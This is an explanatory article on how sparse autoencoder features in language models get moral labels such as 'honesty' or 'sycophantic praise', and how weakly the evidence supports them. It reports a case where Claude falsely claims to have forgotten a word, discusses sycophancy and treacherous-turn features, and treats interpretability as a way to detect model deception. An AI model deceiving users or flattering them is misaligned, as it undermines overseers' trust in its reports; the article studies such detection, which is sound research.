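# Moral labels on sparse autoencoder features: how they are given and what they show

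## What a feature is and what a moral name on it could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few components, called features. These come from a very large set, sometimes of many millions. After training, a person or another language model looks at texts on which a feature is active and gives the feature a short label. Many labels name mundane things, such as a bridge, a punctuation mark or a type of legal text. Some are moral, such as "honesty", "deception", "sycophantic praise" or "empathy".

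Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. Research on them has grown quickly, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies. Moral labels draw particular attention because they seem to offer a way to check a model's honesty from its internal computation, without relying on its answers. Whether they do depends on what each label refers to.

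### How a language model carries information

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, often several thousand. Later layers can use what an early layer has detected, such as that a sentence is in French or that the speaker is under oath, only if these vectors encode it.

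Looking for such facts in a single neuron, one entry in the list, mostly fails because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in an image-recognition network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

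Information seems to lie along directions rather than in single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result about word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Because a direction can run at any angle to the axes, a single coordinate, or neuron, may reflect several meaningful directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains polysemantic neurons this way.

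A network can represent more features if their directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so they interfere little. Elhage and colleagues add that it is very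 unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Training can produce neurons that respond to more than one thing even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive cues, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one cue and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training will favour the neuron that responds to two, even though its meaning is less clear.

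### The sparse sum

An SAE is an attempt to recover the slanted directions. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the activation vectors from one place inside it (eight billion of them, in the work of Bricken and colleagues) and train the SAE to reproduce each one from a few parts. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, the reconstruction is

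$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction. $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, which is the full set that one SAE learns. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector with as many entries as $\mathbf{x}$ that stays the same for every text. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and it changes from token to token. The constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the baseline to which the SAE adds the feature terms.

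The first layer of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ works as a template. The encoder multiplies it by $\mathbf{x}$ entry by entry and adds up the products, so a closer match gives a larger number. The number $b_i$ shifts the threshold that the match has to exceed. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree.

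Training adjusts all the directions, templates and constants to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over the training vectors. The first term is the squared distance between a vector and its reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with every active feature. $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training gives up to keep features at zero. $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ is the length of direction $i$. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

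In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of about 34 million features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. No feature captures the remaining variance, so no label covers it. The method is still in use, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives nearly the same equations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe some newer variants that keep a fixed number of features per token or learn a threshold for each feature.

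In an invented example, an SAE might rewrite the vector at the word "truth" in a courtroom oath as the baseline, plus 7 times direction 41, plus 3 times direction 9,006, plus a couple of hundred smaller terms. The loss doesn't refer to the text's subject matter, such as courts or honesty, or to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training doesn't use a direction's effects on later predictions, so those effects can serve as a separate check.

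Researchers hope that the sparse description of the vectors with the lowest training loss will match the concepts the model actually uses. This hope is reasonable if superposition is roughly the right picture, but Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for interpretable features. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any, and Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model in some sense consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

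When training ends, a feature has only a serial number, and somebody has to work out what it tracks before naming it. This can be easy. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that is active on apostrophes. Removing it reduced the model's prediction of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe, more than any other prediction. The feature is not active on some apostrophes, which other features are active on, but anyone can see whether an apostrophe is there. It is much less clear what to look for when the label is "honesty".

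### Four readings of "honesty"

Suppose a feature is labeled "honesty". It is active when a witness in a transcript swears to tell the whole truth, when a character in a novel confesses to a theft, and when the model, asked to check its arithmetic, writes that its earlier total was wrong. Suppose someone also claims that the feature is part of why the model admitted the mistake. The label could then describe four different things.

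A label such as "honesty" could name a *topic*, meaning that the feature activates on text that is about honesty or uses its vocabulary. A witness's oath to tell the truth would qualify even if the witness then lied, and so would an essay on lying. On this reading, the feature only has to group passages by subject.

On a *portrayal* reading, the label means that somebody in the text is behaving honestly. The feature then has to track whether what a speaker says matches what that speaker knows. It should be active on "The watch is in my drawer, I took it on Tuesday", which contains no word for honesty, and inactive when a swindler opens with "I'll be frank with you". A feature that tracked only the topic of honesty would probably be inactive on the first and active on the second.

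On the *conduct* reading, an honesty label means that the model itself is being honest in the answer it is giving, so its statement has to agree with what its own computation supports. Conduct is hard to separate from portrayal because the model's answer is also text, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. A feature that responds to confessions in novels may well respond to "my earlier total was wrong" regardless of who wrote it. One test is to paste that sentence into the prompt as part of a colleague's email. If the feature is just as active there, it responds to admissions in general. Fiction provides the opposite contrast, because a model that writes a liar's lines at a user's request portrays dishonesty without deceiving anyone.

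The *motive* reading adds a claim about cause. For "honesty" to name a motive, the model's admission of error has to depend on the feature, and the feature has to respond to the accuracy of the statement. A model might concede the error because the correction is accurate, because the user sounded annoyed, or because apologies tend to follow challenges in its training data, and the feature could be active in all three cases. Even if switching the feature off prevented the admission, the feature might have supplied only the wording of an apology. A motive also has specific content, such as a person's wish that a particular listener not be misled about a particular thing, and the feature's activation is a single number that specifies none of this. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists "sycophancy" among the concepts that SAE units seem to match, but treats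 a record of active concepts as only a potential step towards a record of thoughts.

Each reading thus requires more evidence than the one before. The first requires that the feature tracks a subject, the second that it tracks a speaker's relation to the truth, the third that this speaker is the model, and the fourth that the feature is a cause. A later reading can hold without an earlier one, since a feature could be active when the model corrects itself but inactive on oaths. Still, evidence for topic does not establish portrayal, and evidence for portrayal does not establish conduct. A feature that is active on the oath, the confession and the corrected sum is so far best described by the subject the three passages share.

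Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of features for deception, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". Some of the features they found respond both to instances of a thing and to discussion of it, which leaves their meaning ambiguous. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similar distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, help to push the output towards positive wording, or carry the model's own judgement of the sentiment, and these claims need different tests.

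### Interpretive projection and wishful mnemonics

Interpretive projection means reading into a feature more of a moral word's ordinary meaning than the evidence for the label supports. In everyday speech "honesty" can have any of the four readings, so a label based on courtroom transcripts also suggests meanings that the transcripts don't support. The idea is close to anthropomorphism, which *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) defines as the projection of human attributes such as intentions and emotions onto nonhuman things. But people can also project without attributing anything human to the model, for example by taking a feature that tracks courtroom vocabulary to be a detector of honest characters. The inference from the label is mistaken even if the model is honest, since a model could be honest while its feature labelled "honesty" tracks oaths.

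In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an April 1976 paper on bad habits in artificial intelligence research, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called this habit the wishful mnemonic. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, describes it as naming a thing after what one would like the program to do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott as saying that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

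McDermott thought that naming code by its purpose is liberating in ordinary programming, where the programmer already understands the task. The remark appears in the longer extracts in *danger of suggestive terminology*, an essay on loaded words in AI research. Such names become a problem when they stand for an ability that nobody has yet built. As a compromise, McDermott suggested naming a part for its intrinsic properties, as in NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

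SAE features start with the kind of neutral names that Drew McDermott asked for. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is 34M/31164353. Nobody designed it to represent a bridge, and people labelled it only after looking at what activates it. This is a real improvement on naming part of a program UNDERSTAND. The old problem returns when people label a pattern in a handful of passages with a word that means far more. Using only serial numbers wouldn't solve this, because nobody can search millions of them. A literal description in the style of NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER might solve it. Feature 9,006 could be labelled "first-person statements that admit or promise the truth", which is clumsy but makes a claim that a few well-chosen sentences could refute.

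Scholars disagree about how much harm a loaded name does among experts. LaCroix and colleagues cite Rainer Rehak, who holds that such terms do no harm when specialists talk to one another, because they know the narrow sense. Mitchell thinks the shorthand can also shape how experts see their own systems without their noticing, and McDermott expected the programmer to be the first person misled. Mitchell's view seems better for feature labels, because a researcher who searches a dictionary for "deception" is already using the labels to pick candidates before any test begins.

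### Description and verdict

Moral words also evaluate what they describe, and philosophers call such words "thick". Calling praise sycophantic means that it is insincere or undeserved, and that this is a fault. Researchers can test the descriptive part, for instance by checking whether the feature stays inactive on deserved praise. The judgement that it is a fault comes from the labeller and cannot be confirmed from activations. "Warm encouragement" might fit the same passages, and "tactful omission" might fit some passages labelled "deception". The activation values $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ are the same under either name.

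LaCroix and colleagues suggest that researchers use more neutral wording with journalists and policymakers, replacing "honesty" with reliability under specific benchmarks and "empathy" with sentiment-conditioned response templates. These phrases remove the moral judgment, but they would suit features badly, because a feature is not a benchmark score and a technical phrase can be as wrong as a moral one about what activates it. The choice of label still affects how readers interpret results. A chart of a feature rising during training looks like a warning if the feature is labeled "sycophantic praise" and like progress if it is labeled "warm encouragement".

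## How features come to be called "honesty", "empathy" or "sycophantic praise"

A feature can get its label in two ways. Someone may have a language model describe every feature in a dictionary, or may start from a concept such as deception and search for features that fit it. In both cases the label is based on much the same evidence, a small set of passages on which the feature is active.

### From passages to a label

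In automated interpretation, a language model writes the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to SAE features, basing each label on very little text. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the feature's activation on every token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then picked the 20 fragments with the strongest activation, gave GPT-4 five of them with the rescaled values, asked it to suggest when the feature fires, and used its answer as the label.

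Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked on a much larger scale. They collected activations over 10 million tokens. To label each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 passages with the active tokens marked. At their prices, labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Each passage was only 32 tokens long, and they expect the procedure to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

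This limit matters for moral words because thirty-two tokens, or about two dozen words, can show a character saying "I never touched the money" but usually not whether the character did. A labeller that sees only the line can't tell an honest denial from a lie and has to go by tone and vocabulary. The labelling model is also prompted to describe what the text of the marked passages has in common, and it has no information about what the model being studied was doing when the feature was active.

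The choice of passages also changes the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only top-activating examples, they got concise labels that described those examples well but fitted weaker activations badly. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths produced labels that covered more cases, but some were too broad to mean much. Some features have no good description in terms of input. One makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern.

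### Scoring a label

A plausible label can be wrong, so Bills and colleagues added a test, now called simulation scoring. A language model receives the label and some new passages, without the feature's activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the actual values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

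Here $a_t$ is the actual activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages. The result is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and near 0 if they are unrelated. In an invented example, a feature is active on parts of an oath, and a model predicts its activations from two rival labels:

| | I | swear | to | tell | the | truth | Score |
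|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "honesty" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Predicted from "oaths in court" | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.85 |

Both labels score well because the sentence is an oath about truth. The gap between 0.95 and 0.85 comes from guesses about single words, so it is a poor reason to prefer "honesty". Better evidence would come from passages that only one label fits, such as a soldier's oath of loyalty or an essay on candour between friends.

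Real scores are usually much lower. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The label "legal terms and court case references" sounds reasonable but scored only 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues tested each label on only ten fragments, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. Scores fell when they used random fragments alone, though they expected such small random samples to understate the true match.

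Labels for neurons did worse. OpenAI's summary, which has the same title as the paper by Bills and colleagues, reported labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8. The company warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that the method was a long way from revealing behaviours like dishonesty. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) supports the warning with a stricter test of the same GPT-4 labels. It treats a label as the claim that a neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. By that standard, even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled the concept.

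Paulo and colleagues asked a model yes-or-no questions instead of having it predict exact activation values. In *detection*, the model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on them. Both methods cost at most a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, and both include passages on which the feature is inactive, which simulation traditionally left out. Human ratings of 81 labels against passages correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

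A label can get a good detection score and still fit many passages where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was not. Suppose that a model, given the label "honesty", picks out 80 of the active passages and correctly rejects all the inactive ones. It is right in 180 cases out of 200, so the label scores 90%. But a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so a million passages would contain at most about 100 active ones. If one in every thousand of the others also concerns honesty, about 1,000 more passages would fit the label, and a random sample of 100 inactive passages would probably include none of them. The feature would then be active on at most about 80 of roughly 1,080 passages about honesty, or 7%.

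A feature's sensitivity is the share of passages about a concept on which it is active. Measuring it requires passages that fit the label and were chosen without looking at the feature. Paulo and colleagues list the choice of inactive passages as something to improve.

### Explainers that test their own labels

Newer systems check a label while writing it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 read ten top-activating examples for a feature and propose four explanations. GPT-5 then writes a new text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right. The system runs the text through the model under study, measures the activation, and has GPT-5 accept, reject or refine the explanation or try another text. The system can keep several explanations, which suits polysemantic features.

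The tests often narrowed a label. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features, described one feature as active on English contractions with "n't". The feature stayed inactive on new sentences with "won't" and "don't", so the final label covered only "can't". Another feature had a label about locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed that it was active on such code in several programming languages and inactive on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

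Han and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well texts written from a label activate the feature. In layer 23 of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.12 and SAGE's averaged 0.67. In layer 11 of the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.12 and 0.23. These averages are rough because each covers only ten features.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of feedback to train a model that labels features. They insert the feature's direction into the model's activations, and the model writes several candidate labels. Another model writes texts from each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring label and less likely to write a plausible label with a lower score. In one layer of Google's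 Gemma 2 9B, 46% of texts written from the resulting labels activated the feature, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and about 40% for labels by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A fluent label can fail to predict what activates a feature. In one example, Neuronpedia's label for a Gemma feature mentioned coding syntax and web development, but a text about HTML buttons written from that label produced an activation of zero. The trained explainer instead named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from its label produced an activation of about 136, above the recorded maximum of 81.

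This kind of test is useful for a moral label but easy to pass. A model asked for texts about honesty might write an oath, a confession and an essay on candour. Because the test uses the highest activation, "honesty" would score as well as "oaths" even if only the oath activated the feature. SAGE's search for texts that fail the test would be more informative, provided that GPT-5 generates the right contrasts. Its published comparisons with Neuronpedia concern contractions, locks in code, the word "terrestrial" and a Java error message. Whether a character is being honest is harder to check than whether a sentence contains "can't", because the test text has to establish what the character knows.

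Different explainers can also give the same feature different labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that explanations of the same feature often contradict each other, and Han and colleagues make a similar remark. Both offer this as a reason for building their systems, not as a measured rate. Kim and colleagues collected labels from three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) for all 16,384 features of one Gemma dictionary. They built an interface that groups the phrases the explainers agree on, and three interpretability researchers used it to sort the features.

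According to the three researchers' sorting, 45% to 51% of the features had labels that matched their passages. Most of the others, 43% to 46% of the whole dictionary, seemed to have no coherent pattern. Both estimates are rough because each researcher assigned a final category to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest with many errors. A comparison on 233 individually inspected features is more informative. When Kim and colleagues used the automatic scores alone, 58% of the features without a coherent pattern passed as well explained.

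The sessions also showed that a label can influence the person who reads it. One researcher tended to read the explainers' shared phrase before looking at the passages. For one feature the phrase was "missing". The researcher looked for matches, found few and marked the label as faulty, then later noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and marked it as correct. Kim and colleagues describe this and two similar reversals as anchoring. They didn't see it in the two researchers who formed a view of the passages first. "Missing" may well have been a good label, and three people are too few to settle how strong the effect is. A reader who looks for matches to a word as broad as "deception" will find them easily.

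### The moral features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known moral labels come from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues could not inspect every feature in dictionaries of up to 34 million, so they wrote prompts on a concept and looked at which features were most active on particular tokens. Often they kept only features that were active on every prompt in a set and inactive on a contrasting set. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. Automatic labels made the candidates easier to identify, and Templeton and colleagues call such a label a helpful "variable name". Drew McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics was aimed at names of this kind.

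A search usually brings up several candidates. The five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks. Researchers can tell these apart with a few test sentences. Prompts about honesty would presumably bring up a similar cluster, with features for oaths, apologies and the word "honest", but these would be harder to tell apart.

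For most of the features they discuss, Templeton and colleagues print about five short passages, chosen from the 20 that activate the feature most, so readers can compare each label with some of its evidence.

The passages printed for the feature labelled "Empathy / 'yeah me too'" look like film or television dialogue. In each, a character claims to have something in common with someone else. One says "I have braces, too", and others say they are also orphans, also drink or are also Jewish. The second half of the label fits all of these. "Empathy" fits less well, since a person can mention having braces without any idea of how the other person feels. The passages support a portrayal reading, but of a speaker claiming common ground rather than of empathy. Two sentences would help to test this. "That must have hurt" expresses empathy without a shared trait, and "Norway exports fish, and Iceland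 does too" has the same grammar as the passages but no people in it.

The passages for the "sycophantic praise" feature show flattery, mostly of the powerful. Someone toasts the "honest, greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero", and a servant tells a master that his wisdom is unquestionable. This is good evidence of portrayal, because most of the passages contain flattery rather than discuss it. But "sycophantic" also implies insincerity, which readers infer from knowing how courtiers behave in stories, since a sincere hymn uses much the same words. When AI researchers call a model sycophantic, they usually mean that it tells users what they want to hear, which includes agreeing with their mistakes. None of the printed passages shows anyone agreeing with a mistake.

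Most of the sarcastic praise passages are comments from an online forum, where people tell each other that their massive intellect is wasted there or ask for more of their "amazing market insight". They are mocking each other in words close to flattery. If one feature is active on mockery and another on fawning, the two seem to track something about the speaker that a list of flattering words would miss. The pair is therefore the best evidence among these examples that a moral label can reflect more than vocabulary.

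A simpler possible explanation is that the features separate the passages by genre and subject, since the courtiers speak in scripts and praise power, while the mockers write on a forum and praise intelligence. One sarcastic passage does come from dialogue ("Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!"), which is evidence against the feature detecting only forum posts. A better test would put the same compliment into a sincere and a sarcastic exchange. The two features also come from different SAEs, one with a million features and one with 34 million, so they don't show that a single SAE learned to distinguish the two kinds of praise.

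Of all the labels in the study, "openness and honesty" bears most directly on whether a model is truthful, but it has the least published support. The paper gives the feature's serial number and one steering result, but no passages that activate it. In the steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and Claude claimed to have forgotten it. When they raised the feature's activation, Claude answered accurately. Readers cannot tell from the published material whether the feature is active on discussions of honesty, on candid characters or on something else, such as announcements that a secret is about to come out.

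In the same episode, a feature for "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active just before Claude's false claim. The passages for this feature describe people in a "terrible quandary" or in two minds about who should win a court case, and features with similar directions concern trade-offs, legal conflicts, reluctance and guilt. A request to forget something on command involves a conflict between what the user wants and what is possible, and the feature could be active for that reason. Its activity therefore doesn't show that Claude was torn about lying.

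Some of the labels in the study's group on deception and power-seeking also sound more sinister than the passages that activate their features. The feature labelled "Influence / manipulation" is active on advice about staying on a boss's radar and on the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. The one labelled "Secrecy or discreetness" is active on both covert operations and an anonymous gift to a synagogue. "Discreetness" describes the gift fairly, but people can easily drop that word and call it a secrecy feature.

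### Two descriptions of the same feature

An appendix to the study lists many features again with longer descriptions, most of them written by Claude. This makes it possible to compare two labels for one feature:

| Name in the main text | Description in the appendix | Printed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy / "yeah me too" | Expressions of empathy or relating to someone else's experience | Characters who share a trait with someone |
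| Sarcastic praise | Insincere or sarcastic praise | Mock compliments, mostly on a forum |
| Treacherous turns | People exposing their true goals after a triggering event | Companies, prosecutors and others who break faith once they have the upper hand |
| Developing biological weapons | Discussion of the threat of biological weapons | Explanations of why pathogens could serve as weapons |

None of these pairs is contradictory, but the wording affects what the reader notices. "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" names a topic, while "Developing biological weapons" sounds like something a person or a model might do. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that has behaved well for strategic reasons becomes strong enough to stop doing so. The passages behind that label include one about a website that adds advertising once it dominates its market. The longer descriptions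 are closer to the literal names that McDermott recommended.

The list headings add further meaning to a feature's label. The empathy feature appears among the sycophancy features in the main text, but the appendix puts it under "Deception and social manipulation", next to a feature for text that expresses an opinion or takes a stance. Claiming common ground can be a way to manipulate someone, but it can also be kindness or small talk, so neither heading follows from the passages about braces and orphans.

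### What Templeton and colleagues checked

Templeton and colleagues tried to show that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active (specificity), and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a matching way. To measure specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means that the feature is completely irrelevant to the passage, 1 that it is only vaguely related or not near the highlighted text, 2 that it is loosely related to the highlighted text, and 3 that it "cleanly identifies the activating text". Strong activations of all four features matched their labels well, and weaker ones matched less well.

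The four features were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose them because their interpretations are straightforward, and say the four are not representative. They also applied the scale to randomly chosen features, which scored better than neurons. They report no such ratings for "sycophantic praise", "empathy" or "openness and honesty". Ratings might not have shown which label was best, because the scale measures whether a label suits the passages, and several labels can suit the same ones. For example, Claude 3 Opus could fairly give "Your wisdom is unquestionable" a 3 under both "sycophantic praise" and "lavish praise of a superior".

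The study tested a feature for errors in code more thoroughly. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. Templeton and colleagues found that it was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. It was active on a division by zero as well, which involves no misspelling. Each test ruled out a simpler explanation. They chose code because it allows precise statements about what is correct. A comparable series of tests for "sycophantic praise" would include deserved praise, a hymn, and flattery in plain words.

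To test how features affect behaviour, the researchers steered Claude by fixing a feature at an artificial value while it answered. Several of the moral features shifted Claude's answers towards what their labels describe. For example, the "sycophantic praise" feature made Claude give extravagant compliments.

Templeton and colleagues left open the question of sensitivity, which is whether a feature activates whenever its concept is present. They explain that it is hard to produce texts about a concept without bias, and that a feature may stand for something narrower than its top-activating examples reveal. They say the problem gets worse as features become more abstract, and moral features are among the most abstract they found. They did one basic check, on the bridge feature, and found that it was strongly active on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several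 languages. Even for the code error feature, they suspected that other features cover other kinds of error.

Anthropic's researchers trained the SAEs on data that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, and the public data from which they drew the printed passages contained none either. They warn that the passages may therefore fail to show features that specialise in such conversations. Every printed passage also comes from people or fictional characters, so none can show that a feature tracks Claude's own conduct. The features do carry over to conversations, since steering works there and one feature for dialogue and assistants is active on a wide range of such prompts. But a feature that the researchers can use to make Claude flatter someone may or may not be active when Claude flatters someone unprompted.

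Templeton and colleagues are careful about most of this. They write that such features are unsurprising because the training text is full of betrayals, yes-men and killer robots. They also distinguish knowing about lies from lying, which corresponds closely to the four readings. To follow a detective story, a model needs features for both the topic of lying and its portrayal. They are more interested in when these features become active. They also state that they have shown only that the features are plausibly useful for safety, not that any of them is useful in practice.

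The same paper also makes bolder claims. Templeton and colleagues call steering compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses its features, and they present the episode with the forgotten word as a case study in "detecting and correcting deception". The claim about steering is easy to accept for the bridge feature, but the case study on honesty rests on a single prompt, and the feature they noticed before the false answer was the one for dilemmas.

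Templeton and colleagues found that questions users ask Claude about itself activated features related to emotions, consciousness and dangerous AI. They warn that Claude might use features for emotions to tell someone that it has none. Likewise, a feature labelled "empathy" could be active while a model explains that it feels no empathy, and the label would accurately describe the topic.

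## How the training method divides and mixes moral concepts

Every label discussed so far describes a feature that one training run produced. Changing the dictionary size, random starting point or amount of data produces different features, and the sparsity penalty affects the boundaries between features. For a concept as broad as honesty, these choices affect which feature gets the label and which honest passages don't activate it.

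### Splitting

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The smallest has a feature for San Francisco. The middle one has two features in its place, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Bricken and colleagues, who first described this pattern, called feature splitting, saw a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) divide into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

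The sparsity penalty encourages splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own feature, so only one is active. The second description is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has separate features for "blue" and "square".

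Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for honesty, active on oaths, confessions, blunt criticism and corrected sums. In a larger dictionary, each of these might get its own feature, and so might the filler word "honestly". Labellers work from the passages that activate a feature, so they would probably give the name "honesty" to a feature whose passages contain the word, which might well be the one for oaths. The feature for corrected sums would be more relevant to a model's own conduct, but it might be labelled "error corrections in arithmetic", and a researcher who searched for "honesty" would miss it. If the oath feature, labelled "honesty", is inactive while a model corrects itself, that shows only that the model isn't swearing an oath.

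Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features in the two larger dictionaries, but nothing similar in the smallest. Even in the largest, they found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. As a rough rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest had only about 12 million, since about 65% of its features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

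These dictionaries were unlikely to learn a feature for "an AI admits its own error to a user", because Anthropic trained them without any conversations in Claude's chat format. But several features can together represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Similarly, a feature for AI assistants and one for admissions could together pick out an assistant's admission, and neither would have "honesty" in its label.

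### Absorption

Splitting can be harmless if all the resulting features are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a feature for words starting with "L" that splits into one for uppercase and one for lowercase. They also found a more troublesome variant, feature absorption, in which the broad feature still looks intact but fails to fire on certain cases.

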